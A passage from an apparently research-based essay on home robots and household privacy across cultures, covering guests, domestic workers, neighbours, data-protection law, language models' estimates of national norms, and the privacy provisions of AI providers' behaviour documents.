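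One could object that all this is about respect rather than privacy. Nissenbaum's theory supports the objection, because no information flows when a robot dusts a shrine. The two are also worth separating because, if "privacy" covers every way of mishandling something that matters to a family, the idea becomes as hard to test as Altman's theory.

The objection is right about vocabulary but doesn't help a developer much, because the robot needs both kinds of rule, and a rule about altars can easily end up with no department responsible for it. If a privacy team handles recordings and a safety team handles breakages, neither would notice that a robot had put a shrine on the floor without damaging it.

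The two kinds of rule also overlap. The daughter-in-law who stays away from the lamp is following a purity rule, and the robot protects her privacy by not mentioning it. Leah said she found phone calls and news "invasive" on the Sabbath, although they revealed nothing about her. Altman would have called that privacy, since she wanted control over what reached her. In both homes the robot needs to know the same kinds of facts, such as who is present, what day it is and what the family has asked it to leave alone.

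The evidence on robots is much weaker than the evidence on phones and timers. The devices that Woodruff and colleagues saw could not pick up a candlestick, and neither could Temi, which has no arms. Figure's home trials measured whether its humanoids finished tidying, not how they would behave near a Hindu or Orthodox family's shrine. In *Mindful Automation*, Jacobs, Changede and Gradinar (2024) argue that work on home automation concentrates on usefulness and efficiency and should pay more attention to ritual and meaning. A simple first experiment would be to let families direct a robot as it cleans around their altar, and record when each family tells it to stop.

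## What privacy are guests, neighbours and domestic workers given?

A family may protect its privacy before friends come to dinner by shutting the bedroom doors, putting bank letters in a drawer and moving laundry off the sofa. The guests expect privacy too. They may talk about a divorce at the table or take a pill in the bathroom, and they trust their hosts not to monitor them or tell others what they said and did. A home robot could violate the family's privacy by showing guests what had been put away, or violate the guests' privacy by recording them for the family.

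Guests, neighbours and domestic workers are all bystanders, but some can avoid a camera much more easily than others. A dinner guest can go home early, while a neighbour may be recorded without entering the home. A live-in nanny who objects to the camera may lose her job and her housing at the same time.

### What hosts and guests owe each other

Hospitality customs often determine which parts of a home a guest may enter. A man visiting a Qatari family may see only the majlis (reception room), a visitor in Japan may get no further than the genkan (entrance hall), and Mehinaku visitors stay in the shared centre of the house. Some American hosts show first-time visitors round the whole house, including the bedrooms, but those visitors still may not open the wardrobe.

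A guest can also intrude without learning anything. *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots* (Coggins, 2024) gives the example of a visitor who stays too long and doesn't notice that the hosts want the house to themselves. A robot that keeps starting conversations could intrude in the same way, even if it had no memory.

Older customs give less guidance on recording, and people are still working out what is polite. *Examining Power Dynamics and User Privacy in Smart Technology Use* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2023), based on 30 interviews held in Jordan in 2022, quotes one Jordanian householder as saying, "we have to respect our visitors, we do not record them". The householder added that hosts must tell visitors about their cameras. This is one person's account of good manners, and nobody checked whether the cameras were off when visitors came.

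The largest comparison of people's views as residents and as visitors is Despres, Ayala Constantino and colleagues' *My Best Friend's Husband Sees and Knows Everything* (2024). They asked 1,459 people in Germany, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States about smart devices, with each person answering about both their own home and other people's homes. They asked about general concerns before mentioning privacy, so as not to suggest the answer. For the questions about settings and protection, the survey software picked one device in the participant's home and one in other people's homes, from those the participant thought affected their privacy most.

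| | In their own home | In other people's homes |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a concern about smart devices | 51% | 33% |
| Felt at least somewhat comfortable with them | 80% | 73% |
| Knew some or all of the device's privacy settings | 63% | 10% |
| Did nothing to protect their privacy from the device | 53% | 66% |
| Had been in a conflict about a device | 19% | 5% |

People mentioned fewer concerns as visitors, although they knew far less about the devices. Short visits, trust in friends and manners probably explain some of this. One participant in the UK felt less in control because "I have to respect other people's homes, and how they run their home". Guests who keep quiet cause no conflict, so the low rate of conflict is poor evidence that guests are content.

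Video was the third most common concern in other people's homes but not a common one in participants' own homes, where some knew who could see the footage or had cameras only outdoors. Hidden cameras worried visitors most.

Participants seldom mentioned talking to the owner as a way to deal with security cameras in other people's homes. Of the tactics they mentioned, 29% were avoiding the camera, 11% were covering themselves, and 7% were asking the owner for information. Avoidance works with a camera on a shelf but fails when a robot carries drinks around the room. 1X also advertises that its NEO robot can open the door, so a guest may be on camera before the host greets them.

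Whether participants were at home or visiting generally made more difference than their country. Participants in Mexico were the most comfortable with smart devices but also the most likely to have concerns about them. They and the Americans were the most likely to protect themselves. Despres and colleagues recruited online and offered the survey only in English and Spanish, so their German sample excludes Germans who speak neither.

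The survey covers more countries than most research on bystanders does. *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers published up to August 2024. Of the 56 that involved new research with people, 39 named the participants' countries. Twenty-nine of those 39 recruited only in the United States or Europe, including 17 in the United States alone. Of the other ten, four were in Jordan, three were in China, one was in Malawi and two mixed richer and poorer countries. The reviewers began with computer-science databases, so they may have missed some work by anthropologists, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain much of it.

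Many of those papers propose a "guest mode", in which a device records less or stops recording while visitors are present. Saqib and colleagues note that an automatic version must first recognise who is a guest, and some people find that recognition more invasive than the recording. A host could switch the mode on by hand, but would have to remember. Asking guests at the door to agree to recording is worse, because a guest who refuses must either disrupt the visit or leave.

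Unlike a ceiling camera, a robot can go into another room and stay there until the guests leave. This would be a good default for social visits because it needs no face recognition and the guests don't have to ask for anything.

### Watched at work, and sometimes after it

Sending the robot away doesn't help a nanny who is in the house all day. Albayaydh and Flechais found a clear ranking in Jordanian homes: the head of the family, usually the father, came first, then whoever hired the worker or ran the devices, then visitors, and finally domestic workers. A family that would warn a visitor about a camera might therefore say nothing to the maid. Rank also varied among workers, and one employer said nobody could treat an educated nurse like an illiterate maid.

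The people interviewed disagreed about whether Jordanian norms allow householders to monitor domestic workers. Some householders said that religious families tell workers about their devices, and one regulator said that Islam and his own social culture forbid monitoring workers. Other regulators described a culture in which the head of a household does as he likes at home. These interviews therefore don't give a home robot a single Jordanian norm to follow.

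Most domestic workers in Jordan are women from countries such as Ethiopia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh. Labour-law experts told Albayaydh and Flechais that some employers confiscate workers' passports and keep them indoors for most of the contract. According to activists, a foreign worker who wants to leave early must first repay what the employer spent on recruiting her. One worker asked for higher pay in return for working around smart devices, and the family refused. Another said, "I will not lose my job because of cameras". If such a worker taps "I agree" on a robot's screen, that is very weak evidence of what she wants.

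A migrant worker may also have different norms from her employer's. One of the women had to wear a hijab and loose clothes at work and could not talk to outsiders. Another feared that the family could watch her on camera as she changed or took off her hijab. The families expected these women to follow the household's rules on modesty, but did not have to respect the women's own norms when using cameras.

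Domestic workers have a harder time getting privacy when they live in their employer's home. Coggins draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared public life to a stage on which people perform roles such as teacher or waiter, and argued that they need time offstage. Most people are offstage at home, but a live-in worker is onstage in every room except, at best, her own bedroom. Some Jordanian employers named the worker's bedroom and toilet as private, but Albayaydh and Flechais also found employers who treated her living quarters as part of the workplace. One family put a smart TV with a camera in a worker's bedroom, and she covered the lens with chewing gum.

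Gum would not stop a robot from coming in to collect the sheets. If the owner can steer the robot with a headset, as 1X advertises, an employer could also look around the worker's room from his office. A rule that keeps the robot out of a live-in worker's room unless she invites it in would barely inconvenience the household, since she can carry her own sheets to the door. It is one of the better candidates for a fixed rule because the worker is the person least able to ask for it.

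The interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Only eight of the 30 participants were domestic workers and seven were heads of household. The rest were regulators, labour-law experts and activists. All of them volunteered to take part, and most of the interviews were in English.

Research suggests that the problem also exists outside Jordan. He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* and report that employers frequently monitor them. Electronic Specifier's *Smart home devices used to monitor domestic workers raise safety concerns* describes interviews with 26 domestic workers and five recruitment agencies in China, where employers used home devices to check on workers' performance.

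### Why employers want cameras

Parents have a serious reason to want a camera near a young child, because a baby cannot tell them that the nanny shook him or left him alone in the bath. Researchers use the term "surveillance as care" for the idea that a responsible parent watches both the child and the carer. Employers in Jordan said they were monitoring their homes rather than their workers, and that smart devices could help with threats to safety and security. The Saudi families in Alsiyat and colleagues' study also used cameras to check on nannies.

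Domestic workers do not object to all monitoring. Some in Jordan said that recordings could prove their good conduct. Workers and families both thought a camera could help a new worker earn trust, after which the family might watch less. One worker seemed willing to accept video without sound. Workers wanted an agreement about when, where and how the family used its devices, but did not expect the family to switch everything off.

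But recordings protect a worker only if she can access them. An employer who accuses a nanny of theft controls the footage that might clear her, and can delete it or show only part of it. Child safety is a reason to have a camera in the playroom during working hours, but not to have one follow the nanny while she phones her sister on her break.

Employers and domestic workers can misread each other about privacy. In *They Didn't Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids*, Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 nannies, au pairs and babysitters in the United States, and 16 parents who employed such workers. Most of the workers were comfortable with smart speakers and televisions, which the parents had bought for other purposes. They were more divided about indoor cameras, which were often there to watch them. Many hesitated to ask whether the home had any, and the parents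 took their silence to mean they didn't care.

*Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes*, by Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues, had already used the same 25 interviews to study how cameras affect relations between nannies and employers, so the two papers should count as one body of evidence. Because of the misunderstanding about silence, a robot that asks only its owner whether the nanny minds being filmed will often get a sincere but wrong answer.

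A home robot is also harder to classify than a nanny camera or a television. Parents might buy one to fold laundry and later discover that it can report when the nanny arrived, how long she spent on her phone and what she gave the children for lunch. By the nannies' reasoning, it would then be a different device, even with the same hardware. The family should have to tell her before using the robot this way.

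Manufacturers have given little thought to these differences between homes. Albayaydh and Flechais interviewed 44 people for *Innovative Technologies or Invasive Technologies?* (2024): 15 designers of smart devices, nine leaders of international companies, eight leaders of local companies, six families and six domestic workers. They found no designers or manufacturers in Jordan or neighbouring countries, only firms that imported devices or assembled designs from abroad. The international companies designed mainly for Western customers. When they adapted a product for another market, they changed its language and regional settings and avoided offensive dialects, but the researchers found no sign that they considered local privacy concerns. A home robot could therefore speak good Arabic but have privacy settings designed for Western homes.

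### Neighbours and the household exemption

A neighbour has no direct control over a device in someone else's house and may not know whom to ask about it. Some of the people Despres and colleagues surveyed changed their route to avoid a neighbour's camera or covered their faces as they passed it. Others, in Germany and the UK, said cameras did not worry them because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though their confidence is only partly justified. The GDPR is the European Union's main privacy law, and the UK largely kept it after leaving the EU.

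The GDPR does not apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, a father who filmed his son's birthday party might owe a privacy notice to every other family at the party. But the exemption also means that a guest who dislikes the camera in a friend's living room may have no claim against the friend under the GDPR.

In December 2014, the EU's Court of Justice limited the exemption by ruling that using a home camera that covers even part of a public space is not a purely household activity. The case concerned František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner who put up a camera after attackers had broken his windows several times. It recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke another window, the recording helped the police identify two suspects, and one of them challenged its legality.

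The ruling meant that data-protection law applied to Ryneš, but it did not make the camera illegal. Under that law, the Czech courts could still consider his interest in protecting his family and property. The court was interpreting an older directive, but the GDPR keeps the same exemption.

A robot that dusts a bedroom with the curtains closed clearly falls within the exemption. One that opens the front door or takes out the bins may film the street and the neighbour's doorstep, which could take it outside the exemption. Ryneš's camera was fixed and recorded continuously, so a court might treat a few seconds of filming at the door differently. The simplest precaution is for the robot not to save anything its cameras capture beyond the threshold.

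The exemption does not extend to the robot's manufacturer. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation applies to companies that provide the means for household data processing. A company that trains its models on footage of a dinner party is using the guests' images for its own business, so it needs a legal basis for handling their data as well as the owner's. The owner cannot consent for the guests, but the legal basis does not have to be consent. The company may argue that it has a legitimate interest in the footage, in which case the guests have a right to be told and to object, but an objection does not automatically stop the company from using it.

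Albayaydh and Flechais write that the GDPR applies to companies, not to smart technology that individuals use at home. Their claim is roughly right for a camera pointed at the owner's sofa, but the Ryneš ruling shows that it is too broad. It is less clear whether the GDPR's household exemption covers parents who film a nanny, because their home is also her workplace. At the time of the interviews, Jordan had no general data-protection law (it adopted one in 2023), and its labour law did not specify whether a smart home counted as a dwelling or a workplace.

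China's Personal Information Protection Law also exempts personal and family affairs, but the country's Civil Code forbids individuals as well as companies to film inside another person's home or other private space without consent. A Shanghai court ordered a resident to remove a facial-recognition doorbell facing a neighbour's home, in a case the Supreme People's Court later published as a model. These rules protect a neighbour more clearly than a dinner guest, because the guest is in somebody else's private space.

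California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without every participant's consent. The law applies even to people recording in their own homes, so it can protect a nanny from a hidden microphone in her employer's kitchen. It does not cover video without sound. A clear notice that a home robot is recording may also remove this protection, because the nanny could then no longer expect the conversation to be confidential.

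### Who tidies up before the guests arrive?

Much of a family's privacy from visitors depends on housework. Coggins (2022) argues in *More work for Roomba?* that housework produces the conditions people need to enjoy a private life at home. Nobody can rest or have a pleasant family dinner without food and a clean place to sit, and someone, usually a woman, has to do the work of providing them.

According to Coggins, robots change housework more than they reduce it. People with a robot vacuum have to pick up clothes and cables before it starts, and free it when it gets stuck under a chair. They often spend as much time cleaning as they did before. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found a similar pattern in 19th-century America, where cast-iron stoves let families eat more varied meals and women spent more time cooking them.

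Coggins focuses on the people who live in a home, but the argument also applies to visitors. A woman may hide a fertility clinic's letter before her mother-in-law visits but leave it on the table when her sister comes. In Nissenbaum's terms, she is choosing who receives the information. A robot that puts everything back in its usual place might pin the letter to the fridge, where her mother-in-law could see it.

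Even a sensible safety rule can expose something private. Tau's robots skip any task that involves medication, so a robot clearing a kitchen counter would leave a bottle of antidepressants there, and the bottle would be easier to notice with everything else gone.

To tidy as the woman does, the robot would have to know who was coming and what they must not find out. To keep something from a guest, the family would be revealing it to the robot, and perhaps to its manufacturer. Some families would reasonably prefer to hide sensitive things themselves before the robot starts. They would then be tidying for the robot as well as for the guests, the kind of extra work Coggins describes.

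Some people would still gain privacy if a robot replaced a cleaner. A man who is embarrassed to let a cleaner see his bedroom may not mind a robot that works without a remote operator. If an operator is watching through the robot, a stranger still sees his bedroom and may also be recording it.

When the robot empties the bathroom bin after a visit, it may find a pregnancy test that a guest left there. A considerate cleaner would throw it away and say nothing. The robot should do the same, even if the host asks what was in the bin.

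## Can a robot infer a household's rules from its country?

When a company sells a device abroad, it usually changes the language and regional settings. It could change a home robot's privacy defaults too. A robot sold in Qatar might start by keeping male remote operators out of the family's rooms, and one sold in India by letting relatives pick up each other's phones.

Country defaults would spare families some work, but they depend on the developer having accurate information about how countries differ, and on households in the same country being similar enough for one set of defaults to suit most of them. Researchers have tested both assumptions for everyday norms, but hardly at all for privacy at home.

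### How well language models estimate national differences

A developer without a survey of every country might ask a language model instead. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) checked four models against the Global Study of Everyday Norms, the survey of 150 public scenarios in 90 societies. They gave each model a society and a scenario, such as arguing at a party, and asked it to estimate the average rating people there would give, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). They asked each question five times and averaged the answers. After exploring the results for GPT-5, they registered two predictions and tested them on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

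A model's estimates can be wrong about the size or pattern of national differences. Suppose a survey asked people in four societies whether a guest may open the fridge without asking, and three models estimated the answers. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Society B | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
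| Society C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Society D | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Spread compared with the survey | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the survey | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far the four values typically lie from their average. Model 1 puts the societies in the right order but makes them too similar, an error the researchers call compression. Model 2 has differences of the right size, but they have zero correlation with the real ones. Model 3 makes both mistakes. It rates opening the fridge as slightly acceptable in society A, where people object to it most.

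The four real models were most like Model 3. The spread of their estimates averaged 43–49% of the survey's, and the correlation averaged 0.23–0.33. Allowing for sampling noise raised these figures only slightly, to 47–54% and 0.26–0.40.

Compressing the differences between societies is sensible when a model has little information about which ones are stricter, because large wrong guesses add more error than small ones. If *k* is the spread of a model's estimates relative to the actual spread, and *r* is the correlation between the estimates and the actual values, the average squared error is 1 + *k*² − 2*rk* times the error from giving every society the worldwide average. With the study's figures, this ratio is about 0.98 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If GPT-5's estimates had varied as much as the actual values, with the same correlation, the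 ratio would have been 1.46. This calculation is rough because it treats averages as if they applied to every scenario, but it suggests that three of the four models' estimates of national differences were little or no better than using the worldwide average.

The same models were good at predicting which behaviours people in a society find more acceptable. Across the 150 scenarios, their estimates correlated with a society's ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. Depending on the model, the estimates were also closer to the society's average than the ratings of 46% to 82% of its respondents. Much of this success must come from what societies have in common, such as disapproval of laughing at a funeral, so these results alone don't show that the models were well informed about each country.

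Accuracy about national differences also depended on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlations averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, giving the models more to learn from. If this applies at home, a model may be better at estimating in which countries people object to nudity than in which countries they object to someone opening a drawer.

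### Language and the default country

The developer could also try asking in the local language. When Eriksson and colleagues did this for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing spread. But more spread is useful only if it matches the real differences. When the researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, the added spread matched the survey better for only two of the four models.

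Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. A model that fully recovered the surveyed differences between the two countries would have scored 1. The four models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English, and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. A robot that set its defaults by its owner's language would therefore have no sound basis for treating a home in Algiers differently from one in Riyadh.

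When no society was named, three models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia came first and the United States second. But Americans' actual survey ratings ranked only between fourth and 24th closest out of 90. A robot with no country setting might therefore follow a model's picture of America rather than a neutral standard, and that picture would be wrong for many American homes too.

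The companies have since released newer models, which may do better. The survey also relied heavily on students, but even when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, the average correlation between its ratings and the students' own was only 0.30.

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) tested older models with requests closer to what users might type. A second AI model judged whether the answers broke a norm from an existing collection. When the requests included the country, violations of norms between people fell from 22% to 16% for Gemini, stayed at 15% for GPT-4o and rose from 4% to 7% for Claude Sonnet. Human experts still need to check those judgments, so the exact rates may change, but naming the country did not reliably reduce violations.

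Cheng and colleagues also separate norms between people from norms between a person and an AI system. They place norms about physical actions in the first group for now, because an AI system would not dine in a restaurant, though they expect the boundary to move. It has already moved for home robots, and even a perfect list of a country's customs would not settle whether people want a robot in the hallway to behave like a guest, a servant or a relative.

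### How much do people in one country agree?

People may agree less about their own country than about foreign ones. For *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read scenarios in which a local custom conflicted with someone's personal preference, such as a visitor who would rather not remove their shoes when the host expects it. They said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. The researchers collected 4,098 judgments on 63 scenarios, set in the participants' own countries, nearby ones and distant ones.

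The researchers measured agreement by the share of people who chose the more popular answer, so a 70–30 split counts as 0.70. Agreement was lowest for scenarios in the participants' own countries. Borah and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people notice more variety within their own group and have simpler ideas about unfamiliar ones. People imagining themselves abroad may also have felt they should follow local customs. Either way, foreigners' agreement about how Indians behave is poor evidence that Indians agree, and a language model may have learned a lot about Indians from what foreigners write.

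In this study, the country where a scenario took place was still the strongest predictor of whether people followed the custom, while age and gender had little effect. But the models could not reliably identify the scenarios that divided people. The best correlation between human and model uncertainty was 0.24, so a robot could not rely on a model to detect when a supposed national custom is disputed.

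Regional differences within a country can be large too. For *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked five people from each of five Indian regions hundreds of questions about everyday life. They treated an answer as a region's custom if at least four of its five participants gave it. They kept 515 questions on which at least one region had a custom. All five regions had a custom on only 132 of these, and they shared the same one on 52 of the 132 (39.4%). Agreement across all the regions was rarest for festivals and rituals, so a single default for household shrines may not suit all of India.

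Five people cannot represent a region with hundreds of millions of inhabitants. The scoring was also strict, treating "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about celebration clothes. The 39.4% figure therefore probably overstates regional differences. The models also chose answers from northern and central India too often when the question did not name a region.

Religion can differ between households in the same country, region and even building. One family may want the robot to stay away from a Hindu shrine, another may want it to keep a Qur'an off the floor, and a third may have no religious objects. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of smart homes, notes that little research has examined how Islamic values affect people's use of such technology. Better national averages would not fill that gap in a country with several religions.

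Norms also change between generations, and models may not capture those changes. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate both current ratings and ratings from about 2003, then compared the implied changes with two surveys. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right more often than someone who assumed that every norm had become more permissive.

A household's rules are especially hard to infer from its country when the family has migrated. A couple who left Iran twenty years ago may have kept customs that their relatives in Tehran have dropped, and their children may follow different customs from both. A robot could not learn any of this from the family's address in Los Angeles, and it might guess wrong if it relied on the couple's country of birth.

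### Applying an average to one home

Even an accurate national average can be wrong about a particular household. Treating a group's average as true of each member is known as the ecological fallacy. If half the homes in a country let a robot into the bedroom at any time and the other half never do, an average rule of "sometimes" would be wrong for every home.

In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) say that country can stand in for culture only if values are similar within countries and different between them. They combined 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. Knowing someone's country would therefore reduce the typical error of a guess about their values by only about a tenth (the square root of 0.8 is 0.89).

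Some countries were never likely to meet these conditions. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Their results suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes than of countries. Taras told Quartz, in *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country*, that he could predict people's cultural values better from their income than from their nationality. The first buyers of home robots are likely to be well off, so their homes may have more in common with rich homes abroad than with the average home nearby.

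The 80% figure concerns values, such as how much people accept hierarchy. No comparable figure exists for norms about bedrooms, letters or altars. Norms about the home could vary less within a country than values do, because a norm is by definition shared and people learn it partly from one another. They could also vary more, since families can keep rules that outsiders never see.

Small errors add up when a robot needs many rules. Suppose each of ten national defaults suits 80% of households, independently of the others. All ten would then suit only about 11% of households (0.8^10). Some preferences go together, so the real share would probably be higher, but most households might still need to correct at least one default.

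Class, religion and occupation might predict a household's rules better than country does, but the robot would have to learn them first. If it noticed a prayer mat and changed its rules about unveiled women, it would be inferring the family's religion from their belongings. Many people would object to that even if the guess were right.

Stereotypes are a related danger. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) asked people from China, India, Iran and the United States to read film plots from their own countries and write down the social rules involved, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same task. Raters found fewer stereotypes in GPT-4o's rules than in the human ones. GPT-4o's rules were about as accurate, but less specific to each culture.

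The model's answers became stereotyped again when the researchers asked it to rate rules as a person from a given country would. It predicted that Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors should not live alone, but Iranian participants' answers varied considerably. It also predicted that a Chinese person would disagree that working all the time is bad. Chinese participants moderately agreed, and many younger Chinese people have pushed back against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week.

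Liu and colleagues chose stereotypical rules for this test and had only five people judge each one, so it does not measure how often such errors occur. Still, it shows that a model can make one country's people seem too uniform, while the models that Eriksson and colleagues tested made different countries seem too alike. A home robot could make both mistakes in a Saudi household, following nearly American rules about drawers and an exaggerated, stereotyped version of Saudi rules about women.

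### Hofstede's national scores

Some researchers explain privacy attitudes with national scores devised by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. According to BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, the original scores came from a survey of employees in one multinational company's national subsidiaries. The current version has six dimensions: power distance (acceptance of hierarchy), individualism, uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with the unknown), masculinity, long-term orientation and indulgence. The scores may appeal to developers because they describe each country with six numbers that software can use.

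Hofstede did not claim that the scores describe individuals. According to Taras and colleagues, he acknowledged that country accounted for just 4.2% of the variation in answers to his survey, and he stressed that his model suits only comparisons between nations. His website, in *The 6D model of national culture*, calls its world maps "rough 'climate maps' of culture". A robot could use the scores as a rough guide to a country, but not to determine a particular household's rules.

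A study of smart-home assistants in China shows how easily researchers can use the scores to explain a finding without testing the explanation. In *Privacy across the boundary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 412 people and interviewed 40 of them. Participants rated privacy risk on a seven-point scale, with an average of 4.55 for data that stayed within the home and 4.89 for data sent over the internet. The average was 4.66 when the assistant's provider received the data and 4.85 when third-party companies did. One participant compared sharing data with third parties to hiring a bodyguard who invites strangers into the house.

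In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues suggest how each of Hofstede's six dimensions might account for these findings. For example, collectivism might make the home feel like a shared refuge, and high uncertainty avoidance might explain the concern about unknown companies. But everyone in the study was in China. People in Brazil or Germany might also worry more once their data leave the house, and if they do, Chinese culture isn't needed to explain that worry.

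The explanation also depends on which source one uses for Hofstede's scores. Zhang and colleagues describe China as high in uncertainty avoidance, and so does a handout from James Madison University. But a table from Grand Valley State University gives China a score of 30, below Canada (48), Australia (51) and Brazil (76). By the same reasoning, that score would imply that Chinese users worry less than Canadians about unknown companies. We can't tell which prediction is right without a Canadian sample.

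Zhang and colleagues present these ideas as hypotheses, warn that their results may not apply elsewhere and call for cross-cultural research. A proper test would ask people the same questions in many countries with different scores. Two countries would not be enough, because they would also differ in law, housing and income. Until such a test is done, developers should not use the hypotheses to configure robots.

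### Where a country default could help

A robot needs default behavior until someone changes its settings. For many families in Doha, a rough Qatari default could be better than a model's approximation of American habits. People in the same country also tend to share schools, media and institutions, which Taras and colleagues accept as reasons to expect some similarity.

In Google's survey of seven countries, the share of smartphone users who shared a phone at home ranged from 8% in Japan to 73% in India. A robot that always guessed that a phone was not shared would be right for 67% of users, averaged across the seven countries. Following the majority in each country would raise that to 74%, which gives an idea of how much a country default might help.

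The whole gain comes from India, the only one of the seven countries where most users share their phones. Kenyans share phones five times as often as Japanese people, but the best guess in both countries is still that a user doesn't share. A yes-or-no default should change for a country only if the local majority differs from it, and a developer can't identify those countries from a model that ranks countries in the wrong order.

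A country default can be right more often than the alternative and still do more harm, because some mistakes are worse than others. In India, the more accurate guess would still be wrong for 27% of users. If the robot hands one of them her sister's phone by mistake, it may expose one of the sister's secrets, whereas refusing to hand over a shared phone only causes some annoyance.

The law is the strongest reason to use location, because a robot can find out which laws apply without guessing about the family's culture. China's limits on reading a child's diary apply even to families who have never heard of them. However, jurisdictions do not always match countries. California has its own rule on recording conversations, and the GDPR covers the whole European Union. The law also does not regulate most household customs, such as who may enter a bedroom.

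### Testing country defaults for homes

The missing evidence is a survey of households about what a home robot might do. It should cover several countries and include enough homes from different regions, religions, income groups and migrant communities to compare them. Researchers would have to specify the people and circumstances in each question, asking, for example, whether a robot may enter a teenage daughter's empty room to collect laundry, or tell a visiting aunt that someone is ill. They should question each adult separately, including live-in workers, and visit some homes to see whether the answers match what people do.

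The researchers could then set defaults using some of the households and test them on the rest. They would compare one worldwide set, a set for each country, and sets based on household facts such as the number of rooms or whether there are small children. They should also have language models guess the same answers from the country alone. For each rule, they would report how many homes the default suited and how serious the mistakes were for the others. If the national defaults did no better than the worldwide one on entering bedrooms, there would be no reason to vary that rule by country.

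## Could one privacy standard serve every home?

A developer who can't rely on country settings might give every home the same privacy standard, which could take at least three forms. A *universal list* would name what is private everywhere, such as letters and bathrooms. A *strict default* would have the robot treat almost everything as private until someone in the household told it otherwise. A *common procedure* would have every robot learn its own household's rules and follow them, except any that broke one of a few fixed rules.

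Suppose a robot clearing a kitchen table finds an opened bank letter. If letters are on a universal list, it would never read the letter in any home. With a strict default, it would leave the letter unread at first, but a couple who do their accounts together could give it permission on the first day. With a common procedure, it would ask whose post it may read, and a fixed rule might still stop it from reading a wife's letter aloud to her husband without her agreement.

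A universal list of what counts as private is the simplest proposal and the weakest. Including phones would get in the way of the many Indian families who share a phone, and leaving out hair would fail to protect women who wear hijab. A list short enough for every society to accept would omit most of what families care about.

Lists also leave out who receives the information. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) reviewed nine studies that applied contextual integrity to language models. They concluded that eight had replaced Nissenbaum's question of whether a flow of information is appropriate with something easier to measure, such as leaks of "sensitive" data or breaches of a regulation.

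AI developers tend to favor single solutions because one system now does many jobs. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, examined 31 papers on protecting what people type into chatbots. More than three-quarters offered a method meant for every use, and over half did not discuss its limitations. All 11 publicly available tools they found were also for general use. Ganesh and colleagues recommend deploying models for specific applications instead. That is hard to apply to home robots, since people want one machine that folds laundry, fetches tablets and opens the door. But one robot could follow different rules for different tasks, such as stricter rules for bathing than for laundry.

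### What existing documents offer

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It generally favours good judgment over strict rules. Privacy is one of many values that Claude should weigh, not one of the few absolute prohibitions. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. It would therefore apply to a robot that ran on an ordinary Claude model, but perhaps not to one that ran on a model built for robots.

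Under the constitution, Claude gives weight to instructions from the businesses that build on it and from their users. It should consider other people's interests, but those people are not in charge of it. A dinner guest who asked a home robot to stop filming would probably be one of these other people. Claude should take her discomfort into account, but the constitution does not give her request the same standing as the owner's.

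OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a firmer privacy rule, which neither users nor outside developers can override. The model "must not respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people". What counts as private "depends in part on context", so the same rule can protect different information in different settings. In OpenAI's example, the model may give out a mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later updates, most recently in August 2026, but the main changes listed do not concern privacy.

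The Model Spec covers models that outside companies use in their own products, so it could apply to a robot. But its privacy rule restricts only what the model discloses, so a robot could follow it and still walk in on someone in the bath. Another provision lets the model summarise or translate sensitive material that a user supplies, on the assumption that the user has the right to share it. This works well for a man who wants help with his own medical report, but a mother could also hold her daughter's diary up to the robot's camera and ask for a summary. OpenAI's terms forbid using its services to violate other people's rights, but OpenAI concedes that the model will often lack the context to judge.

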